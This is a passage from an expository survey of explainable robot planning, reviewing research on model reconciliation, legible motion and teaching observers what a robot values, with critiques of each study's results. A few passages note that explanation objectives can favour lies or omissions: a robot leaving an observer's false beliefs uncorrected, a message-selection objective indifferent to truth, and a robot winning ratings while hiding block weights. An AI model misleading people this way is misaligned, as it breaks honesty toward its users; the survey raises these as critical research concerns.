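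Checking every model would be slow, since ten possible features give 1,024 models. Sreedharan's group checks only the two extremes. In the most permissive model, actions have all the helpful effects they might have and none of the doubtful preconditions. In the strictest model, they have all the doubtful preconditions and none of the doubtful helpful effects. A plan that works in the strictest model works in all of them, and if no other plan beats it in the most permissive model, none beats it in any model. After Fetch's first correction, the strictest model still requires a crouch that tucking doesn't provide, so the plan fails there and the search continues. With the second correction, the plan passes both tests. For sets of 16 models, this method reduced the average time from over fifteen minutes to about five, but it saved no time for sets of two.

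A conformant explanation may tell people things they already know. In one search-and-rescue example, the robot is unsure about four features of its commander's model, which gives 16 possible models. It explains that it can't use its hands, that clearing rubble requires hands, and that a certain passage isn't clear. The commander already knows that clearing rubble requires hands. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that such redundancy can annoy people and reduce their trust in the robot.

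The same method can produce a single explanation for several people. It treats features that all their models share as certain and features that only some of the models contain as possible. In a demonstration with a commander outside the building and a teammate inside, the robot gave three corrections. Both people needed two of them, and only the teammate needed the third. The robot can also explain its plan to each person separately, which takes more time but avoids giving the commander the unneeded correction.

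### Asking before explaining

The robot can shorten its explanation by asking questions. Suppose Fetch asks whether the observer thinks it has to crouch before moving. If the observer says no, Fetch only needs to explain that moving requires a tucked arm. If the observer says yes, Fetch only needs to explain that tucking makes it crouch. In both cases the observer hears one correction instead of two.

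The wording of the question can change what the observer believes. In an example from Sreedharan's group, the robot asks whether the commander is aware that a path has collapsed, which also informs the commander of the collapse. Similarly, if Fetch asked "Are you aware that I have to crouch before moving?", an observer who wasn't aware would learn it from the question and answer "no". Fetch would then explain the tucked arm, but the question would have led an observer who didn't know that tucking makes the robot crouch to expect a separate crouch, which is the one case this explanation can't handle.

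*Here's What I've Learned* (2021) uses this effect. It starts from the hypothesis that people learn about a robot from the questions it asks. It models a person who works out from the robot's last few questions what it has learned, and the robot chooses questions that will reveal this. An explaining robot that asks questions would have to update its estimate of the observer's model both after asking a question and after hearing the answer.

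To decide whether to ask, the robot compares how much it would have to explain after each answer. Suppose that after one answer it needs no corrections and after the other it needs three, while explaining without asking takes two. A standard search adds the costs of both branches, gets three, and doesn't ask. Sreedharan's group adds the cost of the cheaper branch to a discounted cost of the dearer one:

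$$\min(c_1, c_2) + \gamma \max(c_1, c_2)$$

With $\gamma = 0.4$, the value Sreedharan and colleagues used in their tests, the question scores 1.2 and the robot asks it. A small $\gamma$ makes the robot gamble on getting the convenient answer. If it gets that answer, it can stop, even if the observer still has false beliefs that don't affect the plan. They concede that leaving those beliefs uncorrected could count as lying by omission.

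In their tests, asking the observer questions reduced the number of corrections only slightly. Across fifteen planning problems with simulated observers, the conformant explanations contained 56 corrections, 25 of which concerned features the robot was unsure about. The version with questions used 49 corrections but asked 25 questions. Asking is worthwhile only if answering a question is much easier than taking in a correction. A third version makes assumptions about the observer, finds an explanation that would work if they held, and only then asks whether they do. It found its first explanation in under half a minute on every problem, while the other two often took more than a minute.

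Questions can also aim to identify the observer's whole model. Grover, Smith and Kambhampati (2020), in *Model Elicitation through Direct Questioning*, have the robot pose small planning problems. In their example, a colleague is used to an older robot, and Fetch doesn't know whether this person thinks that moving requires crouching, a tucked arm, both or neither. It asks how they would get it from room A to room B. The four possible answers are to move, to crouch and move, to tuck and move, or to do all three. (The last answer seems to be a slip. Tucking makes the robot crouch in their model too, so a good planner who believed in both requirements would just tuck and move.)

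The robot can tell the two beliefs apart by asking about a situation in which it is already crouching. A colleague who would then move without tucking the arm doesn't think a tucked arm is necessary. Or the robot can propose the plan and ask whether it would work, so the colleague only has to say yes or no. In simulations, Grover and colleagues needed almost one question for each unknown feature, averaging more than nine questions for ten features. Few people would sit through that to understand a single plan, but the questions might be worthwhile for a robot that works with the same person every day.

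### Reaching agreement by dialogue

A robot can also start explaining without any estimate and let the observer's objections guide it. In the dialogue method of Ho and Tran (2022), in *On Model Reconciliation*, the robot sends a plan with a possibly empty set of corrections, and the human can reply in four ways:

- accept the plan as optimal
- point out that some of the corrections are unnecessary
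- say which step of the plan can't be carried out, and why
- offer a shorter plan

In their example, block *a* sits on block *b*, and the goal is to have *b* on top of *a*. The robot proposes to take *a* off, put it on the table, pick up *b* and stack it on *a*. The human thinks the robot only needs to stack *b* on *a*. The robot checks this suggestion against its own model and replies that it would have to be holding *b*. The human then suggests picking up *b* first, and the robot replies that it can't pick up a block that has another on top of it. The human then accepts the robot's plan.

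The human in the example has a third gap. They don't know that the robot can take one block off another only if the first is on the second. Nothing in the conversation reveals this, because it doesn't affect the task. The gap would show up later if the human proposed a plan that took a block off one it wasn't on. The dialogue therefore corrects only as much of the observer's model as the current plan requires, and the robot can't tell how much of the model is still wrong.

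Ho and Tran tested the method on twelve planning problems, altering the human's model in six ways. Agreement took between one and seven rounds. One explanation took only three rounds but contained 41 items, so a few rounds can still mean a lot to take in. The method was slower than those that start with the observer's model, because both sides have to keep replanning. One dialogue took over an hour, nearly all of it spent on planning.

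The simulated human in these tests is a program that finds the shortest plan after every correction and can name the fact that blocks a particular step. Ho and Tran also assume that both sides are truthful, share a vocabulary and never misunderstand each other. A real person might accept a plan out of boredom, and the robot would still count the dialogue as a success.

When a long conversation isn't possible, the robot can assume that the observer has a simplified version of its own model, an option Sreedharan and colleagues describe in their 2024 book. Leaving facts out of a model makes more plans look possible without ruling any out, so the robot doesn't have to defend its own plan and only has to explain why the observer's suggestion would fail. A user who hasn't thought about temperature might ask the kitchen robot to bring the bottle straight from the pantry. The robot then adds temperature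 to the assumed model, where the suggestion now fails because the bottle is warm. If the user instead has a false belief about temperature, the robot's own plan may look wrong too, and the user has to ask about the steps that seem mistaken.

### Learning which actions look strange

All these methods describe the observer's beliefs in the planner's vocabulary. An observer who couldn't list the preconditions of a robot's actions may still notice when the robot behaves oddly, and an agent can learn from such reactions.

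Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, assume that people make sense of a robot by assigning each of its actions to a task. In their example, a rover has to put a resource in storage and observe two places. When it drives to the resource and loads it, an observer labels both actions "collect" and expects it to drive to the storage area next. It drives somewhere else, which the observer can still label "observe". Then it turns back without having observed anything, and the observer can't find a label for that. The explicability of a plan with $N$ actions is the share of actions that have a label:

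$$\theta(\pi) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[L(a_i) \neq \emptyset]$$

Here $L(a_i)$ is the set of tasks that the observer assigns to the action $a_i$, and the bracket equals 1 if that set isn't empty. To predict the labels for new plans, Zhang and colleagues train a conditional random field, a statistical model that labels each item in a sequence partly from its neighbours. The planner then looks for a low-cost plan that is likely to get labels for most of its actions.

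They tested this with a robot that builds towers from blocks, some of which are heavy but look the same as the light ones. The robot prefers to move light blocks even if that takes more actions, which puzzles people who can't see the difference. The training data came from 23 problems that the researchers labelled by hand and expanded to about 15,000 examples by renaming the blocks. Thirteen participants then watched videos of the robot solving eight new problems with two planners. They found 97.3% of the actions explicable when the robot used the learned labels and 77.8% when it only minimised its costs. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated the plans' comprehensibility 9.65 on average with the learned labels and 6.92 without them.

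Zhang and colleagues chose test problems in which the optimal plan was likely to look odd, so the difference would be smaller in everyday use. The result still shows that labels from a few people can predict the reactions of others, at least in a task with one obvious goal and one hidden property. But the robot gets its high ratings by moving heavy blocks when light ones would be better for it. It never mentions the weight, so the observers are no better prepared for its next unusual plan.

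### Predicting the effect of an explanation

In *Model-Free Model Reconciliation*, Sreedharan, Olmo and colleagues (2019) have the robot learn how explanations change people's reactions. "Model-free" means that the robot has no model of the observer. Its own model is a Markov decision process, in which actions can have chance outcomes and earn rewards, and a policy specifies the action to take in each state.

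Their example is a warehouse robot that carries packages from racks to a chute. It recharges at a docking station, where it also has to take fragile boxes for inspection. On some parts of the floor it has a 25% chance of slipping. A new employee sees it make an occasional detour to the station and wonders why. Describing the robot's whole model would be too much, but explaining only the puzzling action may not work either. If the robot says that the station recharges its battery, an employee who thinks the battery is full still won't understand the detour.

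The robot has a fixed set of messages about its own model, such as "fragile boxes need to be inspected at the station". For each step it takes, it has to predict whether a person who has received certain messages would find the step explicable. A step $\langle s, a, s' \rangle$ consists of a state, an action and the state that follows. In theory, the labelling function is

$$\mathcal{L}(\langle s, a, s' \rangle, m) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the best policy in the observer's model, updated with } m, \text{ could produce the step} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

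where $m$ is the set of messages. The robot can't calculate this without the observer's model, so it learns an approximation $\hat{\mathcal{L}}$ from people who have labelled steps as explicable or inexplicable after reading different messages. To explain a sequence of $n$ steps, it chooses the messages that minimise

$$C(m) + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( 1 - \hat{\mathcal{L}}(\langle s_i, a_i, s_i' \rangle, m) \right)$$

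The first term is the penalty for sending messages, and the second is the number of steps that remain inexplicable, multiplied by a weight $\alpha$. Suppose each message adds 1 to the score and the detour has four steps that would puzzle the employee. The score is $4\alpha$ if the robot says nothing, 1 if it sends one message that explains all four steps, and 2 if it sends a second message as well. Lower scores are better, so the robot should send one message if $\alpha$ is above 0.25 and say nothing if it is lower.

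This objective does not require the messages to be true, so the designer has to keep false ones off the list. In ordinary model reconciliation, by contrast, the agent can only make corrections that agree with its own model. Sreedharan and colleagues call the similarity between finding useful explanations and finding useful lies "rather troubling".

The study recruited 45 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. All participants first learned that the robot can't pass through racks, that it goes to the station when its battery is low, that a green sign means a full battery, and that it should take the shortest route. After a short test, they watched the robot eight times. It had a full battery but still went to the station because it was carrying a fragile box. Participants saw the first run without any explanation and then received seven messages in random order,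 labelling the steps as they went.

The researchers excluded seven people who had found nothing odd in the first run. They used the labels from the other 38 to train a decision tree, which predicts a label by applying a series of simple tests to the step and the messages. The tree's average score was 0.935 in ten-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains the tree on nine tenths of the data and tests it on the rest.

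The tree also found a shorter explanation than the formal method. To make the detour optimal in the observer's model, the robot has to say that the box is fragile and that fragile boxes need an inspection. The tree predicted that the second message would be enough, since people who hear it can infer that the box is fragile. A planning model can't make that inference, because it treats unstated facts as unknown or false. To the researchers' surprise, the tree also predicted that people would accept the robot's slips without being told about them, perhaps because the slips didn't harm the plan.

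The score of 0.935 is hard to judge without knowing how often people called a step inexplicable, since most steps in a run are ordinary moves. The data also came from people who had just learned the same facts, and excluded the seven who reacted differently. The study shows that people with similar knowledge are consistent enough for a simple predictor to learn from them. It didn't test whether the single message satisfied new participants.

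### Remembering what the user expects next

A robot can model even less of the observer by storing only which action the person expects after each of the robot's actions. Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) propose this in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* for robots programmed with beliefs about the world, goals (desires) and plans they have committed to (intentions).

For each action $a$, the robot keeps a set $\mathcal{N}(a)$ of expected next actions. If its next action is in the set, it says nothing. Otherwise it gives an explanation and adds the action to the set. A robot that starts with empty sets explains every pair of consecutive actions the first time it occurs, but a designer can fill in obvious pairs, such as opening a door and going through it. The robot can also keep separate sets for different users, because the person who told it to clean the kitchen knows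 why it is going there and someone else in the house may not.

In their main example, a user asks the robot to put the used cups on the table into the dishwasher. The robot is closer to the table, but it goes to the dishwasher first. To explain this, it collects the conditions that led it to adopt its current plan and any larger plan the current one belongs to. Then it looks ahead for the first action that will change one of these conditions. Here that action is opening the dishwasher, so the robot says it is going to open the dishwasher because the door is closed.

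Wang and colleagues based this design on an online survey of 33 students, doctoral researchers and faculty members. Each participant read at least three of six descriptions of a kitchen robot doing something unexpected. They rated their surprise from 1 to 5, said whether they wanted an explanation, and rated the usefulness of six explanations on the same scale:

| What the explanation contained | Average usefulness |
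|---|---|
| The conditions that mattered for the action | 4.38 |
| These conditions and a redundant action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| The overall goal | 1.59 |
| The unexpected action itself | 1.53 |

The overall goal probably scored so low because the scenarios already described the household task. The participants wanted to know what about the situation made the robot do the task this way.

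Across 120 answers, each additional point of surprise multiplied the odds of wanting an explanation by 3.30 (95% confidence interval 1.93 to 5.62). This partly supports the decision to explain only unexpected actions. However, if the analysis treated the surprise ratings as numbers from 1 to 5, the fitted equation implies that about 42% of people who were not surprised at all would still want an explanation, compared with 89% of those who rated their surprise 3. The confidence interval is also too narrow if the analysis treated several answers from one person as independent.

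The algorithms themselves have run only in a simulated household, without users. One likely difficulty is that the robot stores pairs of actions but not the reasons for them. Once it has explained why it went to the dishwasher first, it will treat that move as expected, even when the dishwasher is open and it goes there for another reason. It also assumes one explanation was enough, whether or not the user understood it.

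### When a new observer differs from earlier ones

A predictor that learns from earlier users works for a new user only if the new user reacts similarly. Sreedharan, Olmo and their co-authors acknowledged this and suggested sorting users into types. Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2021), in *Not all users are the same*, built a system that does this and compared it with a single predictor for all users.

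For each earlier user, the system finds the smallest set of messages that would make the robot's behaviour explicable to them, then groups users who need similar messages. It increases the number of groups until adding another does little to reduce disagreements within them. Then it learns a separate labelling function for each group.

With a new user, the robot starts from a guess about how common the types are and updates it after each reaction:

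$$b_{k+1}(t) \propto b_k(t) \prod_{i} P(l_i \mid \tau_i, m, t)$$

Here $b_k(t)$ is the probability that the user belongs to type $t$ after $k$ rounds, $l_i$ is the user's label for the step $\tau_i$, and $m$ is the set of messages so far. Suppose two types are equally likely, and 90% of the first but 10% of the second would be puzzled to see a rescue robot pick up a first-aid kit. A puzzled user then has a 0.9 probability of belonging to the first type. The robot can also hold back an explanation to see how the user reacts.

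In a simulated rescue mission, Soni and colleagues created five types of supervisor, each with two false beliefs that the others didn't share. One type thought that refuelling was a waste of time and that puddles would damage the robot. Each message and each inexplicable step carried a penalty of 1 unit, with varying weights on the messages. The best version of their system had a penalty about 1 unit higher than an explainer that knew the supervisor's type from the start, while the single predictor's penalty was about 12 units higher. In a simpler navigation task, the differences were below 1 for the best version and above 7 for the single predictor.

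The single predictor did so badly partly because the types had nothing in common, and real users would probably overlap more. The grouping was correct in three of four simulated settings. In the fourth, it merged two types, but this did no harm because both already found all the robot's behaviour explicable and needed no explanation.

Soni and colleagues then tested personalised explanations on 40 people, assigning each of them one of the five types and teaching them its false beliefs. Half received explanations that adapted to their reactions, and half received explanations designed to work for all five types at once. This makes the study a direct comparison between learning about the observer and hedging:

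| Average result | Explanations for all types | Personalised explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 120 seconds | 101 seconds |
| Steps still inexplicable at the end | 1.45 | 0.65 |
| Score on a four-point quiz about the task | 2.6 | 3.45 |

All three differences were statistically significant, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.04. The participants who received explanations covering every type ended up more confused and remembered less, even though those explanations should have left nothing inexplicable. This is probably because they had to find the few messages that concerned them among others that didn't, an effort that robustness doesn't account for.

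However, the study was designed so that every participant fit one of the robot's types. The robot had learned those types from simulated users, and the researchers then taught participants exactly those users' beliefs and told them to accept the robot's explanations. The study therefore shows that personalising helps when the types are right, but not that a robot could discover useful types among people with their own longer-held and less uniform beliefs.

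If a user fits none of the types, the robot could still become almost certain of the least wrong one, because the probabilities of the types always add up to 1. It could guard against this by checking whether the user's reactions were improbable for every type, and going back to asking questions if they were. Wang's robot avoids the problem if it starts with empty sets for each user, but it then has to explain nearly everything it does to a new user.

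## Treating the observer as someone who infers goals from behaviour

Most of the methods so far assume that the observer knows the agent's goal and wonders why the agent pursues it in this way. But someone who walks into the kitchen and sees the robot reaching towards two bottles may not know which one it is reaching for, and has to infer this from the movement. An agent that models this inference can choose what to do, show or say so that the observer infers the right goal.

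The idea comes from psychology, where Gergely Csibra and György Gergely distinguish two directions of inference. When we see someone pour coffee beans into a grinder, we infer they want coffee, and when we know they want coffee, we expect them to grind beans. Both inferences rest on the principle of rational action, the assumption that others pursue their goals efficiently. Even infants show surprise when an action doesn't fit its goal.

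### Legible and predictable motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) uses these two inferences to define two properties of a robot's movement. Motion is legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the goal from it. It is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. The two can conflict. Suppose a robot is reaching for the right-hand one of two bottles. The predictable movement is to reach straight for it, but for the first half of the reach an observer can't tell which bottle is the target. Swinging the hand out to the right reveals the target sooner, but is not what an observer would expect.

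Predictability in this sense is close to explicability. Chakraborti and colleagues use "predictability" more narrowly, for behaviour that lets an observer who knows the goal tell which plan the agent is following. If two equally short routes lead to the pantry, both are explicable, but the observer can't predict which one the robot will take.

To plan legible motion, the robot needs a formula for the observer's inference. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, which builds on the earlier paper, derive one from Bayes' rule. Suppose the robot has moved along a path $\xi$ from its starting point $S$ to a point $Q$. The observer considers every way of getting from $S$ to a possible goal $G$, treats costlier ways as exponentially less likely, and asks what share of them begins with the observed path. Replacing all these ways with the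 cheapest one gives

$$P(G \mid \xi_{S \to Q}) = \frac{1}{Z} \exp\bigl( -[\,C(\xi_{S \to Q}) + V_G(Q) - V_G(S)\,] \bigr)\, P(G)$$

Here $C(\xi_{S \to Q})$ is the cost of the path so far, $V_G(Q)$ is the lowest possible cost of getting from $Q$ to $G$, and $V_G(S)$ is the lowest possible cost of the whole trip from $S$ to $G$. The expression in square brackets is the extra cost of the robot's detour, if it is going to $G$. $P(G)$ is how likely the observer thought $G$ was before seeing the robot move, and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

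Suppose there are two equally likely goals, and the path so far is no detour for A but costs 4 extra for B. The two goals get weights of $e^0 = 1$ and $e^{-4} \approx 0.018$, so the observer gives A a probability of about 98%. The formula has no separate setting for how sensitive the observer is to cost, but scaling the costs has the same effect. For an observer who is half as sensitive, the detour for B counts as 2, its weight rises to $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$, and the probability of A falls to about 88%. The difference is larger if the observer started out thinking that B was nine times as likely as A:

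| Probability the observer gives to A | Goals equally likely at first | B nine times as likely at first |
|---|---|---|
| Fully sensitive to cost | 98% | 86% |
| Half as sensitive | 88% | 45% |

The same movement can convince one observer of the robot's goal while another still thinks the wrong goal is more likely. Since the robot can't tell which observer is watching, its choice of movement depends on numbers its designer has to assume.

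The legibility of a whole movement is the average probability that the observer gives to the actual goal $G^*$ along the way, with more weight on the early part:

$$\text{legibility}(\xi) = \frac{\int P(G^* \mid \xi_{S \to \xi(t)})\, f(t)\, dt}{\int f(t)\, dt}$$

One choice for the weight is $f(t) = T - t$, where $T$ is the duration of the movement. The robot starts with the most predictable path and changes it little by little to raise this score. The resulting movement is exaggerated, a technique animators have long used to make movements readable, although the robot has no explicit rule for exaggeration. The closer together the two bottles are, the wider it swings. But if the target is the middle one of three bottles, it reaches straight ahead, because bending either way would suggest one of the others.

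### When exaggeration confuses people

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to watch a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB, or a human reach for one of two objects. Some rated how well the movement matched what they had expected, while others stopped the video as soon as they knew the target. On a score that combined speed and accuracy, the legible movements averaged 6.75 and the predictable ones 5.73; random guessing would have scored 2.5. The predictable movements were rated 0.8 points higher for matching expectations on a 1-to-7 scale. Both differences were statistically significant but small, each accounting for about 2% of the variation in responses.

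People found the robot HERB's legible movement at least as predictable as the movement designed to be predictable. When Dragan and Srinivasa asked five more people how they expected HERB to reach for the object, they got five different answers. One person thought its big hand would knock over the other object if it went straight, another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would grasp the bottle from above. The cost function $C$ is supposed to represent what the observer considers efficient, so each of these five people would have needed a different one.

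The formula also has a more basic flaw: it depends only on the difference between detours. A path that costs 50 extra for A and 54 extra for B gives A the same 98% as a path that costs nothing extra for A and 4 extra for B. The robot can therefore keep improving its score by swinging further and further out. A real observer would eventually decide that the robot was broken or had some other goal, but the formula can't represent this because the probabilities of the listed goals always add up to 1.

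Dragan and Srinivasa deal with this by limiting the path's value under their cost function. They tested seven versions of the dot's movement, with limits of up to 320, and analysed answers from 297 people. Legibility rose until the limit reached 40 and then levelled off. They had expected it to fall again, but many people who saw the most exaggerated movements guessed the goal at the very start, before the path became strange. In a follow-up with 90 people, they showed the first half of the movement before asking for a guess. People were less confident about the goal with a limit of 320 than with a limit of 40, and more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither object.

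### Teaching what the agent values

Legible motion shows the observer which of a few possible goals the agent is pursuing. To predict what the agent will do in a new situation, the observer also needs to know how it weighs one thing against another. A passenger in a self-driving car may be frightened when it brakes hard to merge behind another car, unless they know that it puts safety far above speed.

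Inverse reinforcement learning means working out what an agent values from what it does. Machines usually apply it to human behaviour, but it can also model how a human learns about a machine. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a delivery robot that dislikes mud. When the robot takes a two-step detour around a patch, an observer can infer that crossing mud is at least as bad for it as two extra steps. When avoiding the mud would take four extra steps, the robot drives straight through, so crossing is at most as bad as four. The true figure is three. The observer has narrowed the range this far from two well-chosen demonstrations, but would have learned nothing about mud from a hundred trips across dry ground.

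Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, have a simulated car choose such demonstrations. The car's objective is a weighted sum of features, such as its distance from other cars and how much it accelerates or turns. The weights $\theta$ describe its driving style. The car assumes that the observer knows the features and updates their beliefs about the weights with each path $\xi_i$ they see:

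$$P(\theta \mid \xi_1, \dots, \xi_n) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$$

The agent always drives in the way that is best by its own weights, so it can choose only which traffic situations to show. It picks up to ten, one at a time, each time choosing the situation that most raises the probability the observer assigns to its true weights.

The choice depends on $P(\xi_i \mid \theta)$, how likely the observer thinks a path would be if the car had the weights $\theta$. A perfect learner would rule out any weights for which the path is not exactly optimal. The car needed to show such a learner only one example, because every other set of weights it considered would have produced a slightly different path. People can't see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues tried modelling more forgiving observers, who either keep any weights whose best path is close enough to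 the observed one or make weights gradually less likely as the distance grows. They measured distance in three ways: by how good the two paths are under those weights, by how far apart they are on the road, and by whether they follow the same strategy, such as merging in front.

The researchers tested these models on 161 people, who watched the chosen examples and then tried to pick the car's path from four options in each of six new situations. Each answer was scored by the person's confidence, from 1 to 7, counted as negative if the answer was wrong. The best results came from the examples chosen for an observer who keeps all weights whose best path runs physically close to the observed one. This model did significantly better than the perfect learner (p = 0.025), but the researchers had singled it out because it did best in the same experiment, which biases the comparison in its favour.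 Most of the other forgiving models hardly improved on the perfect learner. The number of examples made no difference.

The best model was not significantly better than a tougher baseline, in which people watched the car in eight random situations (p = 0.23). Huang's group looked for the reason and found that some examples had misled people. Those who had seen the car cut in front of another car, but never merge behind one, were worse at recognising when it would merge behind than people who had seen no merging at all. Those who had seen only cutting in seemed to conclude that the car always does this. Someone inferring the car's priorities would have understood that it cuts in when there is room and drops back when there isn't.

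The researchers then required the car to show at least one example of every strategy. With this addition, the best model narrowly beat the random examples (p = 0.049, before any correction for the number of comparisons), while random examples that covered every strategy did not. Choosing examples with an observer in mind therefore seems to help a little, but the benefit depended on the coverage requirement, which is unrelated to inverse reinforcement learning. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that the method also needs the car's true weights to be among its candidates.

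### People who copy instead of inferring

The people who thought the car always cuts in assumed its behaviour was a habit that would continue. Imitation learning similarly predicts that an agent will do what it did in the most similar case, without inferring a goal. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) asked what happens when an agent chooses examples for an observer who infers goals, but the observer predicts by imitation learning instead, or the reverse.

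The researchers used two tasks. In one, an agent moves around a grid of tiles whose colours have different values for it. In the other, an agent chooses which of two HIV drugs to give a simulated patient, based on six blood measurements. For each task, they produced one summary for a learner who infers values and another for a learner who copies. They tested the summaries on simulated learners and on 147 people recruited online. Each person studied one summary, then predicted what the agent would do in nine new cases. The researchers disguised the names of the disease, the drugs and the measurements so nobody could rely on medical knowledge.

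| Share of correct predictions | Simulated learner who copies | Simulated learner who infers values | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV task, summary for copying | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| HIV task, summary for inferring values | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| Coloured tiles, summary for copying | 0.78 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Coloured tiles, summary for inferring values | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.37 |

Random guessing would score 0.25 in the HIV task and 0.20 in the tile task. The simulated learners did very badly with the wrong summary, scoring around chance or below in the tile task.

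In the HIV task, people behaved like the simulations. When Lage and colleagues asked them how they made their predictions, 78% said they looked for similar cases, and only one person described working out what the treatment was for. They did significantly better with the summary for copying. However, this summary showed twelve separate cases, while the other showed four sequences of three. Successive states of one patient are likely to resemble each other, so the separate cases may have been more useful simply because they were more varied.

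In the tile task, the choice of summary made no difference. About 27% of people described inferring the agent's values and 15% described copying, while the other answers were too vague to classify. Those who inferred values got 66% of their predictions right, compared with 27% for those who copied, but even they did equally well with both summaries. People evidently brought something to the task that the simulated learners lacked. Some also brought unhelpful assumptions, such as that the agent was heading for the centre of the screen, although they had been told that only the colours mattered.

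Lage and colleagues suspect that people copy when a task is unfamiliar. If so, an agent can't rely on a single model of how its observer learns, because the same person may infer goals in a kitchen but copy when reading a medical chart. Even when the right model was chosen, people's predictions were much less accurate than those in the simulations, and fewer than half were correct in the HIV task.

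### Showing people what they don't expect

A demonstration teaches most when it differs from what the observer expected. After seeing the delivery robot go two steps out of its way to avoid mud, the observer may well think that it strongly prefers to avoid mud and would go four steps out of its way too. Seeing it drive through the mud when the detour is four steps corrects that belief. To find such demonstrations, a robot has to keep track of what the observer has concluded so far.

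Standard inverse reinforcement learning compares the robot's path with every path that departs from it by one action and then continues optimally. Some of these alternatives make little sense to a person. For example, one avoids the mud at first and then drives through it later, which no consistent set of values would lead the robot to do.

Lee and colleagues' robot instead keeps a set of all the weights the person might still believe in. It samples from this set and works out what a person with those beliefs would have expected to see in each possible demonstration. Then it picks the demonstration that rules out the most weights, removes the weights that no longer fit, and repeats the process. The researchers call this counterfactual scaffolding, and they combined it with feature scaffolding, which introduces the features gradually. For example, the robot shows how it weighs mud against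 distance before it brings in a charging station.

The analysis covered 212 of the 216 people recruited, divided into four groups that received one, both or neither of the two techniques. Without counterfactual scaffolding, the robot judged its demonstrations by the standard one-action alternatives and showed them in order from less to more informative. Everyone learned about three robots, each with three features. The instructions named the features but not their weights, and abstract shapes replaced things like mud so that people couldn't guess the weights. After five or seven demonstrations, participants drew the robot's best path in six new situations, two easy, two medium and two difficult.

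A test counted as difficult if few of the weights the person might still consider possible would lead to the right path. People got 86% of the easy tests right, 71% of the medium ones and 40% of the difficult ones. The measure worked this well despite the very rough assumption that, after the demonstrations, people would know only which features had positive weights and which had negative ones.

Using the person's expectations to choose the demonstrations had mixed results. It lowered the share of correct answers on easy tests from 0.90 to 0.83 (p = 0.002) and raised it on difficult tests from 0.37 to 0.44 (p = 0.048). Over all the tests together, it had no significant effect. The four groups did not all follow this pattern:

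| Share of correct answers | Easy tests | Difficult tests | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither technique | 0.91 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Gradual features only | 0.88 | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| Expectations only | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| Both techniques | 0.91 | 0.45 | 0.68 |

The entire loss on easy tests came from the group whose demonstrations took account of expectations but didn't introduce the features gradually. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few demonstrations may have been too far from what people expected, and so hard to understand. This is consistent with the table. Someone who knows nothing about a robot and first sees it do something surprising that involves three features at once may not be able to tell which feature explains it, and would then lack the basic knowledge that easy tests require. When the features were introduced one at a time, the demonstrations could be surprising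 without confusing people.

The method also assumes that people draw every conclusion a demonstration supports. If someone misses the point of the first demonstration, the robot will still choose the second as if they had understood it, and its estimate of what they know will become increasingly inaccurate. The robot in this study couldn't detect this because it tested people only after it had finished teaching them. Lee and colleagues propose alternating between teaching and testing.

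Mental effort may also help explain the results on the difficult tests, but it can't explain the loss on the easy ones. People whose demonstrations took account of their expectations reported more effort and replayed the demonstrations more often. The group that received both techniques reported the most effort and had the highest overall score, while the group that did badly on easy tests found the task no harder than the two groups without counterfactual scaffolding did. The comparison is also flawed, because the group that did badly on easy tests didn't see the method at its best. Without adjustment, the method would have shown this group fewer demonstrations than the others, so the researchers evened out the numbers by having it choose less informative demonstrations for two of the three robots.

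### Choosing what to say

An agent that can talk doesn't have to rely on demonstrations. *Expressing and Recognizing Intentions* (Persiani, 2022) describes a passenger on the way to the office whose self-driving car suddenly turns off the main road to avoid a traffic jam. A car that had worked out what its passenger expected could have announced the new route before turning.

*Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, which Persiani and Thomas Hellström wrote for a 2022 conference and posted online in 2025, gives a rule for choosing such announcements. The robot has a plan $\pi_R$ and beliefs $b_R$, and it estimates how probable the user thinks these are. It measures the difference between its own model and the user's expectation as $-\log P_h(\pi_R, b_R)$, where $P_h$ stands for the estimated observer model. The difference is zero if the user is certain of the robot's actual plan and beliefs.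 The robot picks the statement $o$ that leaves the smallest difference:

$$\hat{o} = \arg\max_{o} \, \log P_h(\pi_R, b_R \mid o)$$

The robot says whatever makes its actual plan seem most probable to the user. Suppose the user considers four plans of the same length equally likely, so the actual plan has a probability of 25%. If the robot mentions an action that belongs to all four plans, the probability stays at 25%. An action that belongs to the actual plan and one other raises it to 50%, and an action that belongs only to the actual plan raises it to 100%. A false statement about the plan would make the user rule out the actual plan, so the robot never has a reason to make one.

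Ten people tested the method by playing an operator who meets a robot in a warehouse. The robot's goal was to collect two coloured objects and leave through one of three doors, and it revealed its plan one action at a time. After each action, participants chose between three possible goals or said they didn't know. A robot that recites its plan in order begins by saying it will go to the central corridor, which it would do whatever its goal was. A robot using the informative method begins with the objects it will pick up and the door it will leave through. With the informative method, participants named the right goal 85% of the time after hearing a fifth of the plan, or about two actions. To reach that level, they needed half the plan when the robot recited it backwards and almost the whole plan when it recited it in order.

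This is a large difference for such a small study, but the robot could have done even better by stating its goal, since most of the plan follows from it. The study only let the robot name actions, and those it named first were closest to a statement of the goal. The method would be more useful where the user already knows the goal but is wrong about something else, such as the robot's beliefs, which the same formula also covers. The study didn't test how well people come to understand those beliefs, because the participants in the warehouse could see the whole scene.

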